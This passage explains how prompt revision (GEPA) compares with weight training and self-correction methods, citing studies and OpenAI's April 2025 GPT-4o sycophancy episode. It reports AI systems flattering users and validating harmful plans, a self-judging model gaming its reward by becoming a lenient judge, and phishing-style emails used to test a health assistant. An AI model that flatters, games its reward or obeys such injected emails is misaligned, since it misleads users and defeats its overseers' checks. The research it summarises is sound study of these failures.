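4. When the budget of attempts runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average validation score.

GEPA keeps a pool of prompts that score best on at least one validation task, even if their average is lower. Always revising the prompt with the best average gained 6.05 points over four tasks, compared with GEPA's 12.44.

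The rival method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and software gives each a reward r. Training then makes an answer more or less probable according to its advantage:

advantage = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one of four answers is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all four are wrong, they score the same, so the model learns nothing from that question.

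The table gives the scores for Qwen3 8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights. GRPO used 24,000 attempts on each task.

| Task | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several searches) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims against documents) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
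| PUPA (protecting private information) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.23 | 48.91 | 54.85 | 3,936 |

GEPA scored about 6 points higher than GRPO on average, but this lead came from the four tasks outside mathematics, where GEPA was ahead by an average of 10 points. On the two mathematics tests, GRPO was ahead by nearly 3 points on average, although one of them, AIME, has only 30 problems.

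Part of GEPA's advantage may also come from written feedback. GRPO received a score for each attempt, while the model revising GEPA's prompts also received written feedback on why an attempt had failed. GRPO's 24,000 attempts were also relatively few for reinforcement learning, since Agrawal and colleagues cite recent work that used hundreds of thousands.

Both methods used the tasks' own scores to decide what was better. The model diagnosed its failures, but the score determined whether a revised prompt was kept. The result therefore supports changing the text, but provides no evidence for using the model's self-assessment to judge the revisions. It also provides little evidence about RLHF, because no person compared any answers.

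### Later comparisons

Follow-up studies in 2026 changed the models, tasks or training method, and their results are less favourable to prompts. *Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) compared GEPA with a method closely related to GRPO on Qwen3-8B. In CodeIO, a model predicts a program's output, and HoVer-hard is a difficult version of the claim-checking task. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

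| Method | CodeIO | HoVer-hard |
|---|---|---|
| Original model and prompt | 22.8 | 2.6 |
| GEPA's prompt only | 30.2 | 10.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 41.4 | 19.7 |
| Both, in alternation | 43.7 | 22.9 |

Training did clearly better this time, probably in part because it ran for much longer. On CodeIO, it ran for 1,100 steps of 256 attempts, or about 280,000 in total, nearly 12 times GRPO's budget in the original study. Agrawal is first author of the GEPA study and a joint first author of this one, so the test is not independent, but it also isn't a rival group's attempt to discredit GEPA.

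Changing both the prompts and the weights gave the best results, and the two became adapted to each other. On a separate HoVer-hard test, the jointly trained model scored 21.2% with its own prompt and 17.9% with one that GEPA had written for the original model. A retailer should therefore test its prompt again whenever the model's maker releases new weights, though the old prompt may still be useful. In the original study, prompts that GEPA had developed on Qwen3 8B raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a different company's model, by 9 points, compared with 12 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

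*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2026) also reports that changing prompts and weights together works better than changing either alone. In *TherapyGym* (2026), which trained a small Qwen model to act as a therapist in simulated conversations, GRPO scored higher than GEPA, and GEPA scored higher than the original prompt. A language model assigned the scores, and the two methods may not have used the same amount of computation.

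Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, ran GEPA on two newer models without a GRPO comparison. On 250 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8-27B. DeepSeek's gain came mainly from formatting answers so that the grading software could read them. Neither model improved on 500 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark on which the original study had found a gain of 20 points. The newer models may have needed less help, and their version of the task supplied the documents instead of requiring a search.

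Selection by score can also mislead, even when every score is accurate, because the best of several prompts on a small test may simply have been lucky. Giummarra and colleagues estimate the gain that luck alone would produce as

σ / √n · √(2 ln k)

Here k is the number of prompts, n is the number of validation tasks, and σ is the standard deviation across tasks of the difference between a prompt's score and the original's. For DeepSeek on HotpotQA, with nine prompts, 100 tasks and a σ of 0.181, luck alone would produce a gain of about 3.8 points. GEPA's chosen prompt gained only 1.3 points on those tasks and lost 0.8 on new questions.

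### What a prompt can draw on

A common argument for training is that a prompt can only draw out what the weights already hold. The weights fix how a model responds to every possible context, and a prompt merely selects one of those contexts. Giummarra and colleagues call the resulting limit headroom:

headroom = best score that any text could produce − present score

Training can raise the best score a model could reach with any prompt, whereas rewriting the prompt cannot. Headroom is the gap between the current prompt's score and that best score. Nobody can measure it directly, because nobody can try every prompt. If GEPA finds a better prompt, the headroom was at least as large as the gain, but a better prompt may still exist even if GEPA finds none.

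Results from tic-tac-toe seem to fit the argument. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026), GEPA made Qwen3-8B a better player but left it well short of a comparison player called one_step. Its play also became more repetitive. Over 200 games against one opponent, the number of different games fell from 96 to six. The paper concludes that better knowledge of the game requires changes to the weights, though one unsuccessful search cannot prove that no prompt would work.

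The argument is weaker when the prompt brings in something new. The assistant's weights don't contain the 14-day limit, but the assistant can apply it after reading one sentence. A calculator likewise supplies a result that the model might have got wrong. In such cases, the model only needs to have learned how to use what the context provides.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this on harder material by having GPT-4o write programs for a recently introduced AMD chip. They scored the programs by the average share of the chip's vector capacity (its ability to do many calculations at once) that they used. With up to ten attempts and feedback such as error messages, GPT-4o reached 4.25%. Adding passages from technical manuals raised this to 16.33%. GEPA, which could look up relevant passages while revising the prompts, reached 30.52%. With one of GEPA's finished prompts, GPT-4o reached 26.85% without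 searching the manuals as it wrote the programs. These are early results, and GEPA revised its prompts using the same programs it was scored on, so the prompt might do less well on others.

A model may lack the skill to use new information. For a mathematics test, Tiwari and colleagues used a model that was weaker at following instructions. Training its weights raised its score from 20.0% to 47.2%, and the prompts added almost nothing.

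Reinforcement learning also depends on what the model can already do. According to *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), GRPO makes a model reliable on problems it already solves occasionally. Tiwari and colleagues tested a model on a puzzle it almost never solved, which involved finding a path through a network. With reinforcement learning alone, scores stayed near zero for about 250 steps. When GEPA also revised the prompts, using feedback on where each path had gone wrong, scores began to rise at around step 50. With the early prompts, the model solved only a few puzzles, but training could reinforce those successes.

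### Speed, cost, scope and reversibility

Where both approaches could work, the choice depends on practical differences.

| | Change to the context | Change to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Works from the next conversation | Needs data, training and testing first |
| Cost | Cheap to make, with extra computation on every use | Expensive to make, with little or no extra computation afterwards |
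| Scope | Conversations that include the text | Everyone who uses the new version of the model |
| Reversal | Delete the text | Restore a saved copy of the earlier weights |
| Inspection | Anyone can read it, but its effects need testing | The numbers reveal little, so its effects need testing |

Suppose training would cost £20,000 and a longer prompt would add £0.002 to each reply. Training becomes cheaper after 10 million replies. A large chatbot may send that many in a day, but a small retailer may never do so. Both options also require tests to show that the change works. *Agents That Improve Over Time* (2026), the abstract of Victor Dibia's QCon AI talk about Microsoft's tool for optimising agents, attributes most of the cost of an optimisation run to evaluation. It also recommends that people review proposed changes and that companies introduce them in stages.

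Reading a prompt can reveal faults that would be hard to find in a model's weights. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA's prompt for a coding agent grew from five lines to 103 after one set of tasks and to 195 after a second. The researchers read the prompt and found what appeared to be details of particular tasks from the first set, which was consistent with its poor results on later tasks.

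But a readable prompt can have effects that no reader would expect. Agrawal and colleagues also used GEPA to search for harmful prompts. One had trivia mixed into its instructions, stating that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. With this prompt, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME fell from 76% to 10%, and most of its responses ended with the words "final answer" instead of the answer itself.

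Changing a model's weights can damage abilities that the training wasn't meant to affect. Tiwari and colleagues trained a model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then trained it further on HoVer-hard. Its accuracy fell to about zero within 40 steps and stayed there, although the original model could learn the task. Alternating between training and prompt revision avoided most of this damage, probably because the prompts held some of the task-specific lessons, so the weights had to change less.

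Weight changes can be small and easy to understand. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that performs simulated household tasks and edits its own weights. The agent found that about a third of its steps during practice were wasted on replies that reached the length limit before naming an action. It then changed one block of weights with a few lines of code. With the edit, it completed 45.2% of new tasks, compared with 41.6% without it, and used about 8% fewer tokens. The agent tested each edit against its unchanged self and withdrew the ones that failed. Only one edit survived four rounds, and smaller models of the same family found none that worked.

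### Prompts and training against sycophancy

Sycophancy can appear in any conversation, so there is a strong case for changing the weights. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared training with five prompting methods on questions about personal conflicts. One method added "Be critical" to the prompt. Another had the model retell the user's story in the third person before answering.

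The training method used no human ratings. For each conflict, a copy of the model listed the people affected and judged whether each of them, and the user, would accept a proposed reply. Training then favoured replies that everyone would accept over those that someone would reject.

The original model took the side of the person asking 75.0% of the time when Reddit users had judged that person to be in the wrong, compared with 34.1% after training. It endorsed plans to harm someone 34.4% of the time before training and 3.4% after. No prompt matched the training across all four sets of questions. However, the trained model blamed innocent users more often on one set. A language model scored all the replies.

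The model could already recognise its sycophantic replies when asked how other people would see them, so it had the necessary ability, and training made the better behaviour the default.

What the training rewards also matters. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained another version of the model to prefer neutral replies. This version almost stopped giving explicit verdicts on harmful plans but often validated the user's feelings instead. When a user admitted to cheating on a girlfriend, it replied, "Your feelings are valid".

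### The GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI made ChatGPT more sycophantic by updating GPT-4o's weights, then tried both kinds of repair within two days. It began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

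OpenAI trains its models on a combination of reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

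OpenAI did not publish how it weighted its signals, but a simple example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the users' signal scores the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall by 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If that weight falls to 60%, the flattering reply scores higher by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and reinforcement learning makes flattery more common, even though neither signal's scores have changed.

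By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, which it says was meant to "mitigate much of the negative impact quickly". On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to avoid causing new problems.

The prompt change was a quick, partial fix that left the new weights in place, and OpenAI published no measurements of its effect. Restoring the old version undid the update's changes to the weights, including any improvements. It did not make GPT-4o less sycophantic than it had been before 24 April, and OpenAI had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in the model. For a lasting repair, OpenAI planned to refine both its training methods and its system prompts.

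OpenAI's tests had missed the fault. Its automated tests of behaviour generally gave good results, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Like the new reward signal, this trial relied on users' reactions, so it was likely to favour the behaviour that the signal had encouraged. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users had responded well.

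## Training models to correct themselves, and checking them from outside

A critique-and-revise loop depends on the quality of the model's criticism. Developers can improve that criticism through training, or add a check that does not come from the model. These methods fall between RLHF and prompting, and they differ mainly in who or what judges the answers, both during training and in use.

### Constitutional AI

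In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) used a model's revisions of its own answers as training data. They started with an Anthropic model that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it about 183,000 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The model answered each prompt, then criticised and rewrote its answer four times, using a written principle each time. In one example, it named an app for getting into a neighbour's wifi, criticised this as an invasion of privacy, and then advised against it. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained model to give the revised answers directly.

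In the second stage, this new model wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts, and a language model chose the less harmful answer in each pair according to one of 16 principles written by people. A reward model learned from these choices and from about 135,000 human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the procedure was the same as in RLHF.

The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revised answers were generally less harmful than the originals. Large models did about as well when the researchers skipped the criticism and asked only for a revision. A model can apparently remove harmful content without correctly describing what was wrong with it.

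Errors in the second stage matter more because the model's choices set the reward and therefore affect the trained weights. When the judging model reasoned step by step before choosing, it assigned a probability near 100% to whichever answer it chose. Bai and colleagues therefore limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a probability of 98% corresponds to a reward difference of 3.9, and 60% to a difference of 0.4. The limit reduces the influence of any single judgment but does not remove the judge's systematic errors.

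With too much training, the model became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies to harmful prompts. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

Crowdworkers rated the final model less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm. But the instructions to raters had changed, so this result does not show that the AI judge was better than the human ones. The earlier raters only had to pick the more harmless answer, which favoured evasive replies, whereas the crowdworkers in the final test had to prefer replies that explained their objections.

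### Confidence as a reward

Developers can also use a model's token probabilities as a kind of self-assessment and base a reward on them, without asking the model to judge its own answers. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) had a frozen copy of a model write ten answers to each question. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, averaged over the final answer. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.05 give a gap of 0.85, while 0.4 and 0.35 give 0.05. They then trained a reward model to prefer the more confident answers and used it for reinforcement learning, without human ratings or known answers.

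The table shows results in percent. Calibration error is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, so lower is better.

| Model and task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2, common-sense questions | 54.5 | 61.1 | 25.1 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, school mathematics | 53.7 | 58.6 | 42.9 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B, school mathematics | 85.6 | 88.1 | 12.2 | 12.5 |
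| Gemma 2 2B, elementary questions | 97.0 | 97.0 | 16.1 | 5.1 |

On another arithmetic test, Qwen's accuracy fell by 1.4 points. All the models were small.

Confidence is a sound reward when the model's most confident answer tends to be right. The model doesn't have to be well calibrated, because training uses only the ranking of answers to the same question. A model that is 20 points too confident in every answer still ranks them correctly. In a test on pairs of mathematics answers, reward models trained on confidence picked the answer people preferred 76% to 81% of the time, compared with 97% for reward models trained on human preferences.

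This reward could work for the retailer's refund totals, where a random error may lower the model's confidence in its result, but it would reinforce a confident mistake such as the 30-day limit. Van Niekerk and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend the method for improving reasoning, not for adding knowledge.

Their use of a frozen copy also matters because a fixed judge can be wrong but can't become more lenient during training. *Soft-SVeRL*, a method from May 2026, instead uses the same weights to write answers and to judge them, so training changes both abilities at once. The paper explains that the model can then earn more reward by writing better answers or by becoming a more lenient judge. Without safeguards, it can end up approving everything, so its measured reward rises even as its work gets worse.

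### Training a model to correct its answers

Developers can also train a model to correct itself. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) began with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose accuracy on competition mathematics fell by 11 percentage points when it was asked to check and revise its answers. They first tried supervised fine-tuning on examples of successful correction. One method, STaR, used the model's own successful revisions, and another, Pair-SFT, paired wrong answers with right ones.

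Both methods mostly taught the model to leave its answers unchanged. The Pair-SFT examples also contained the original model's mistakes, so as training went on, the model got better at correcting those mistakes but worse at correcting its own new ones.

Ordinary reinforcement learning that rewarded a correct second answer did not solve the problem either. A model can earn that reward by correcting a wrong first answer, or by getting the first answer right and repeating it. Both strategies can score equally well on the training problems, and the model learned the second strategy.

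The researchers' own method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards correct second answers while a strong penalty keeps the first answers close to the original model's, so the model can't succeed just by improving its first attempt. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. If α is 2, the second answer earns 3 for correcting a mistake, 1 for keeping a right answer and −2 for spoiling one. In principle, a model could earn more by first giving a wrong answer and then correcting it, for a total of 3, than by giving two right answers, for a total of 2. The model did not do this in practice, and 60.0% of first answers were right with or without the bonus.

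The table gives results on 500 mathematics problems. As before, a is the share of wrong answers corrected and b is the share of right answers changed to wrong ones, both calculated from the published figures.

| Method | First accuracy | Final accuracy | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% |
| STaR, with examples of keeping right answers | 53.6% | 54.0% | 6% | 4% |
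| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11% | 7% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2% |

SCoRe's biggest effect on revision was to stop the model from changing right answers to wrong ones. The model still corrected only about one in seven wrong answers. Training raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.4 points, and correction added another 4.4. On programming problems, where the researchers trained Gemini 1.0 Pro, correction added 12.2 points.

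SCoRe combined with majority voting also outperformed majority voting alone when both used the same number of answers, the comparison that Huang and colleagues had called for. Voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 answers, each revised once, raised it by 10.5.

The model judges its own answers when in use, but during training, software checked them by comparing them with known answers or running tests. Kumar and colleagues trained the model for only one round of correction, so the results don't show whether more rounds would help.

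### Reasoning models that check their work

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often check it as they go. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early example, learned to check its working more often without human examples of checking. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated), DeepSeek trained it directly from a pre-trained model and rewarded only correct answers and the required format. During training, it began to pause and reconsider, with phrases such as "Wait, let me reconsider". The training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces everything in a successful response, including the working, so checking becomes more common if responses that contain a check are right more often.

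*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that, even before reinforcement learning, the pre-trained model wrote phrases such as "wait" and "verify the problem" when given mathematics questions. R1-Zero wrote them more often, but its responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate. The checks may still have helped, because a model may check more on harder questions, but the words alone are poor evidence of a real check. *Trust, But Verify* (2025) addresses such superficial reflection by training the model to solve a problem and then judge its own solution, with a rule-based checker supplying the reward for both skills.

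These methods need questions with answers that software can check, and their benefits carry over only partly to other tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training questions and the source of the reward separately. Training on chat requests with a reward model improved performance in mathematics and programming nearly as much as training on mathematics with an answer checker. But on open-ended tasks, models trained with a checker soon stopped improving, whatever questions they trained on, and further gains required a reward model. The experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion weights that answered without extended reasoning, so they don't directly test whether a reasoning model's self-checking carries over to other tasks.

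When there is no checker, a reward model or a language model can judge the output instead, but *From RLVR to RLSVR* (2026) points out that this brings back the judge's biases and limits the trained model to the judge's competence. It proposes turning an open-ended task into one with a known answer, much as pre-training hides a word and trains the model to predict it. Software sets a hidden value and computes the reward from the outcome, so no judge is needed. The method instead assumes that success at the new task correlates with quality at the original one.

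### Learning from people how to improve an answer

Human preferences can also teach a model to revise answers. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, trained a model called PIT to improve an existing answer to a request. Its reward model learned from ordinary human comparisons, but scored how much better one answer was than another rather than how good a single answer was. Because PIT learned from raters' judgments during training, nobody had to describe what makes an answer better.

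PIT first trained the model to improve recorded answers, then to improve the stronger answers of a model trained with RLHF. With both stages, a separate reward model preferred PIT's revisions to the original answers by a margin of 14 percentage points. The margin was 4.4 points with only the first stage and 0.2 with only the second. As with SCoRe, the model needed training on the kind of answer it would later have to improve.

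Whether PIT beat Self-Refine depended on the judge. On requests for help, Self-Refine's revisions came out ahead by 3.9 points when GPT-4 judged, while PIT's led by 3.7 points under the reward model and by 23.5 points when people judged. Wang and colleagues explain that Self-Refine tended to make answers longer, which raised its score with GPT-4, while people disliked the irrelevant detail. The prompt may be partly responsible, since asking a model to be more helpful worked poorly, but asking it to be polite, give the necessary information and stay on topic worked better. PIT has an advantage here because it can learn such criteria from comparisons even when nobody has written them down.

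### Tests, evidence and separate graders

A company that can't train its model can still check the model's work from outside. Running a program reveals errors the model might have missed. A search can supply a missing fact, such as the 14-day limit, though it can also return an outdated help page that lists 30 days.

When work has no simple test, another call to a language model can check it. In Anthropic's outcomes feature, the customer writes a rubric, and a separate grader compares the agent's work with it. The grader has its own context, so the agent's reasoning can't influence the evaluation. The grader identifies what needs to change, and the agent tries again. One customer, Spiral, uses the feature to score drafts against a publisher's editorial principles and the user's own style.

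In Anthropic's tests, using outcomes raised the success rate by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on difficult tasks. Success rose by 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. These figures don't separate the effect of the grader from that of the written criteria, which might have helped the agent on their own.

### How independent is a grader?

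A grader that runs on the same model as the agent has its own context but shares the agent's weights. The separate context should reduce the bias that comes from labelling work as the model's own. But if the agent misreads the guarantee, the grader may well misread it the same way, even with the guarantee's text in its context.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much a second check helps. If two checks each pass 20% of harmful changes and their errors are independent, only 4% of harmful changes get past both. If they make exactly the same errors, 20% get past both, and the second check adds nothing. Most pairs fall in between.

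The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) collects examples of related errors. In one study, a model that set problems and a model that solved them agreed more and more often on wrong answers. In another, model-written code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse. Tests that a model writes for its own program can also reward behaviour that fails in use.

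Better tests can catch many more changes in a program's behaviour. Pu and colleagues' TeSearch searches for small sets of tests that detect such changes. On one coding agent, TeSearch's tests rejected 59.9% of revisions that changed the program's behaviour, compared with 25.3% for the project's existing tests. TeSearch's tests also wrongly rejected 4.0% of revisions that left the behaviour unchanged.

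The retailer can measure how independent its grader is of the assistant. Staff could collect wrong replies written by the assistant and similar wrong replies written by people, then count how many of each the grader passes. If it passes far more of the assistant's, the grader and the assistant probably share errors. A different company's model might share fewer errors with the assistant, but this also needs testing, since models often learn from similar text.

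### Testing a change before storing it

Checks matter most when a change will affect many later tasks. In September 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested several rules for accepting such changes. Their agent, which ran on Qwen3-Coder-Next, repaired programs over 12 rounds. After each round, the model used the results to propose a new instruction of up to 360 characters, and a rule determined whether it was kept. The table gives averages over eight runs. A harmful change is one that lowered the agent's next score on hidden tests.

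| Rule | Changes accepted | Harmful changes | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never change the instruction | 0 | 0 | 0.775 |
| Accept every change | 12 | 6.25 | 0.703 |
| Accept if the model rates its new programs higher | 3.38 | 1.75 | 0.736 |
| Accept if results on visible tests improve | 7.88 | 3.88 | 0.707 |
| Accept only after strict tests, some of them private | 1 | 0.75 | 0.713 |

No rule did better than leaving the instruction unchanged. The strict rule accepted only the first change in each run, and in six of the eight runs that change was harmful. The tests correctly showed that it helped with one kind of task, errors at the boundaries of a range, where the score rose by 0.398. But they didn't cover the other kinds, because the agent had not yet encountered them, and on one of those the score fell by 0.461.

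The researchers then used each accepted instruction only for the kind of task that had produced it. With the same eight changes, the average score rose to 0.816 and none was harmful. In 27 further runs with the tasks in random order, the agent scored 0.848, compared with 0.793 without changes, and none of its 63 accepted changes was harmful. The retailer's note about a late parcel also needs to be limited to the kind of task that produced it.

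These results relied on each task being correctly labeled by type. When the software had to identify the type itself, the score fell to 0.810. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 0.909 without the changes and gained almost nothing from them.

Stricter rules were not always better. Suppose a proposed change is good with probability π. If a rule accepts a share α of good changes, which gain G on average, and a share β of bad ones, which lose L, the rule helps only if

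παG > (1 − π)βL

A strict rule lowers β, but it can also lower α. Once the researchers had limited each instruction to its own kind of task, a looser rule based on visible tests scored 0.036 higher than the strict one, although 11 of the 287 changes it accepted were harmful. A retailer might accept that trade-off for the wording of its replies, but not for the rules on who gets a refund.

*Safe Personal RSI* (November 2026) describes a procedure for testing instruction changes that could affect privacy and safety in Kicker, a personal health assistant. The procedure compares proposed instructions with the current ones, tries to repair any that fail, and keeps the current version if no repair passes. The tests use 29 cases, most of them emails that try to trick the assistant, for example into forwarding medical details. Software checks and an audit by GPT-5.6 Sol identify violations.

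The procedure rejected 20 of 21 attempts to change the instructions, 12 because of risk and eight because the assistant became less useful. The researchers deliberately chose two risky changes, so the high rejection rate doesn't show how well the procedure recognises good changes. On Qwen3-14B, adopting the changes directly would have raised violations from 21 in 140 runs to 39 for one change and 55 for the other.

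In a separate test on GPT-5.6 Luna, a successful repair cut violations from nine in 84 runs to none, and the assistant safely completed all 87 tasks. A general rule about permission, written by a person, did equally well. A retailer that already knows the rule it wants can therefore write it down, though testing is still useful for finding out whether the rule works.

The researchers also found that deleting a memory may not remove it for good. They deleted an itinerary from the assistant's memory, but an entry for it reappeared after an 11-minute wait because the original conversation was still available and the software could extract the information again. If the retailer deletes the 30-day note but keeps the conversation about the late parcel, its assistant could write the same note again.

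### Learning from users' reactions

Conversations with users can also become training data. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, had people play a game with a model that could read images. Each player described three to five abstract shapes out of ten, and the model had to select them. Players often reacted to its choices with messages such as "good" or "try again". After each round of games, the original version of the model classified these reactions. The researchers then trained the playing model on the choices that had received positive reactions.

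Over six rounds, the model's win rate rose from 31% to 82%. The untrained version still won only 33% of games when the researchers brought it back in the last round, so players' improvement alone doesn't explain the gain. Training on positive reactions alone worked better than also using negative ones, which show that a choice was wrong but not what would have been right.

People judge the choices in this method, but the model has to interpret their reactions. Interpreting the reactions was easier than playing the game, since "try again" signals failure in any task. More than 90% of the choices that the model classified as successful had received a positive or neutral reaction.

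The method also assumes that users know whether an answer is right and react honestly. The game satisfied the first condition because players could see the correct shapes. The retailer's customers may not know the refund policy, so they could thank the assistant for a wrong answer. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings in GPT-4o had a similar weakness. Chen and colleagues warn that malicious users could also reward harmful answers. The retailer could use customers' reactions to learn whether its replies are clear, but it should check refund decisions against its own policy.
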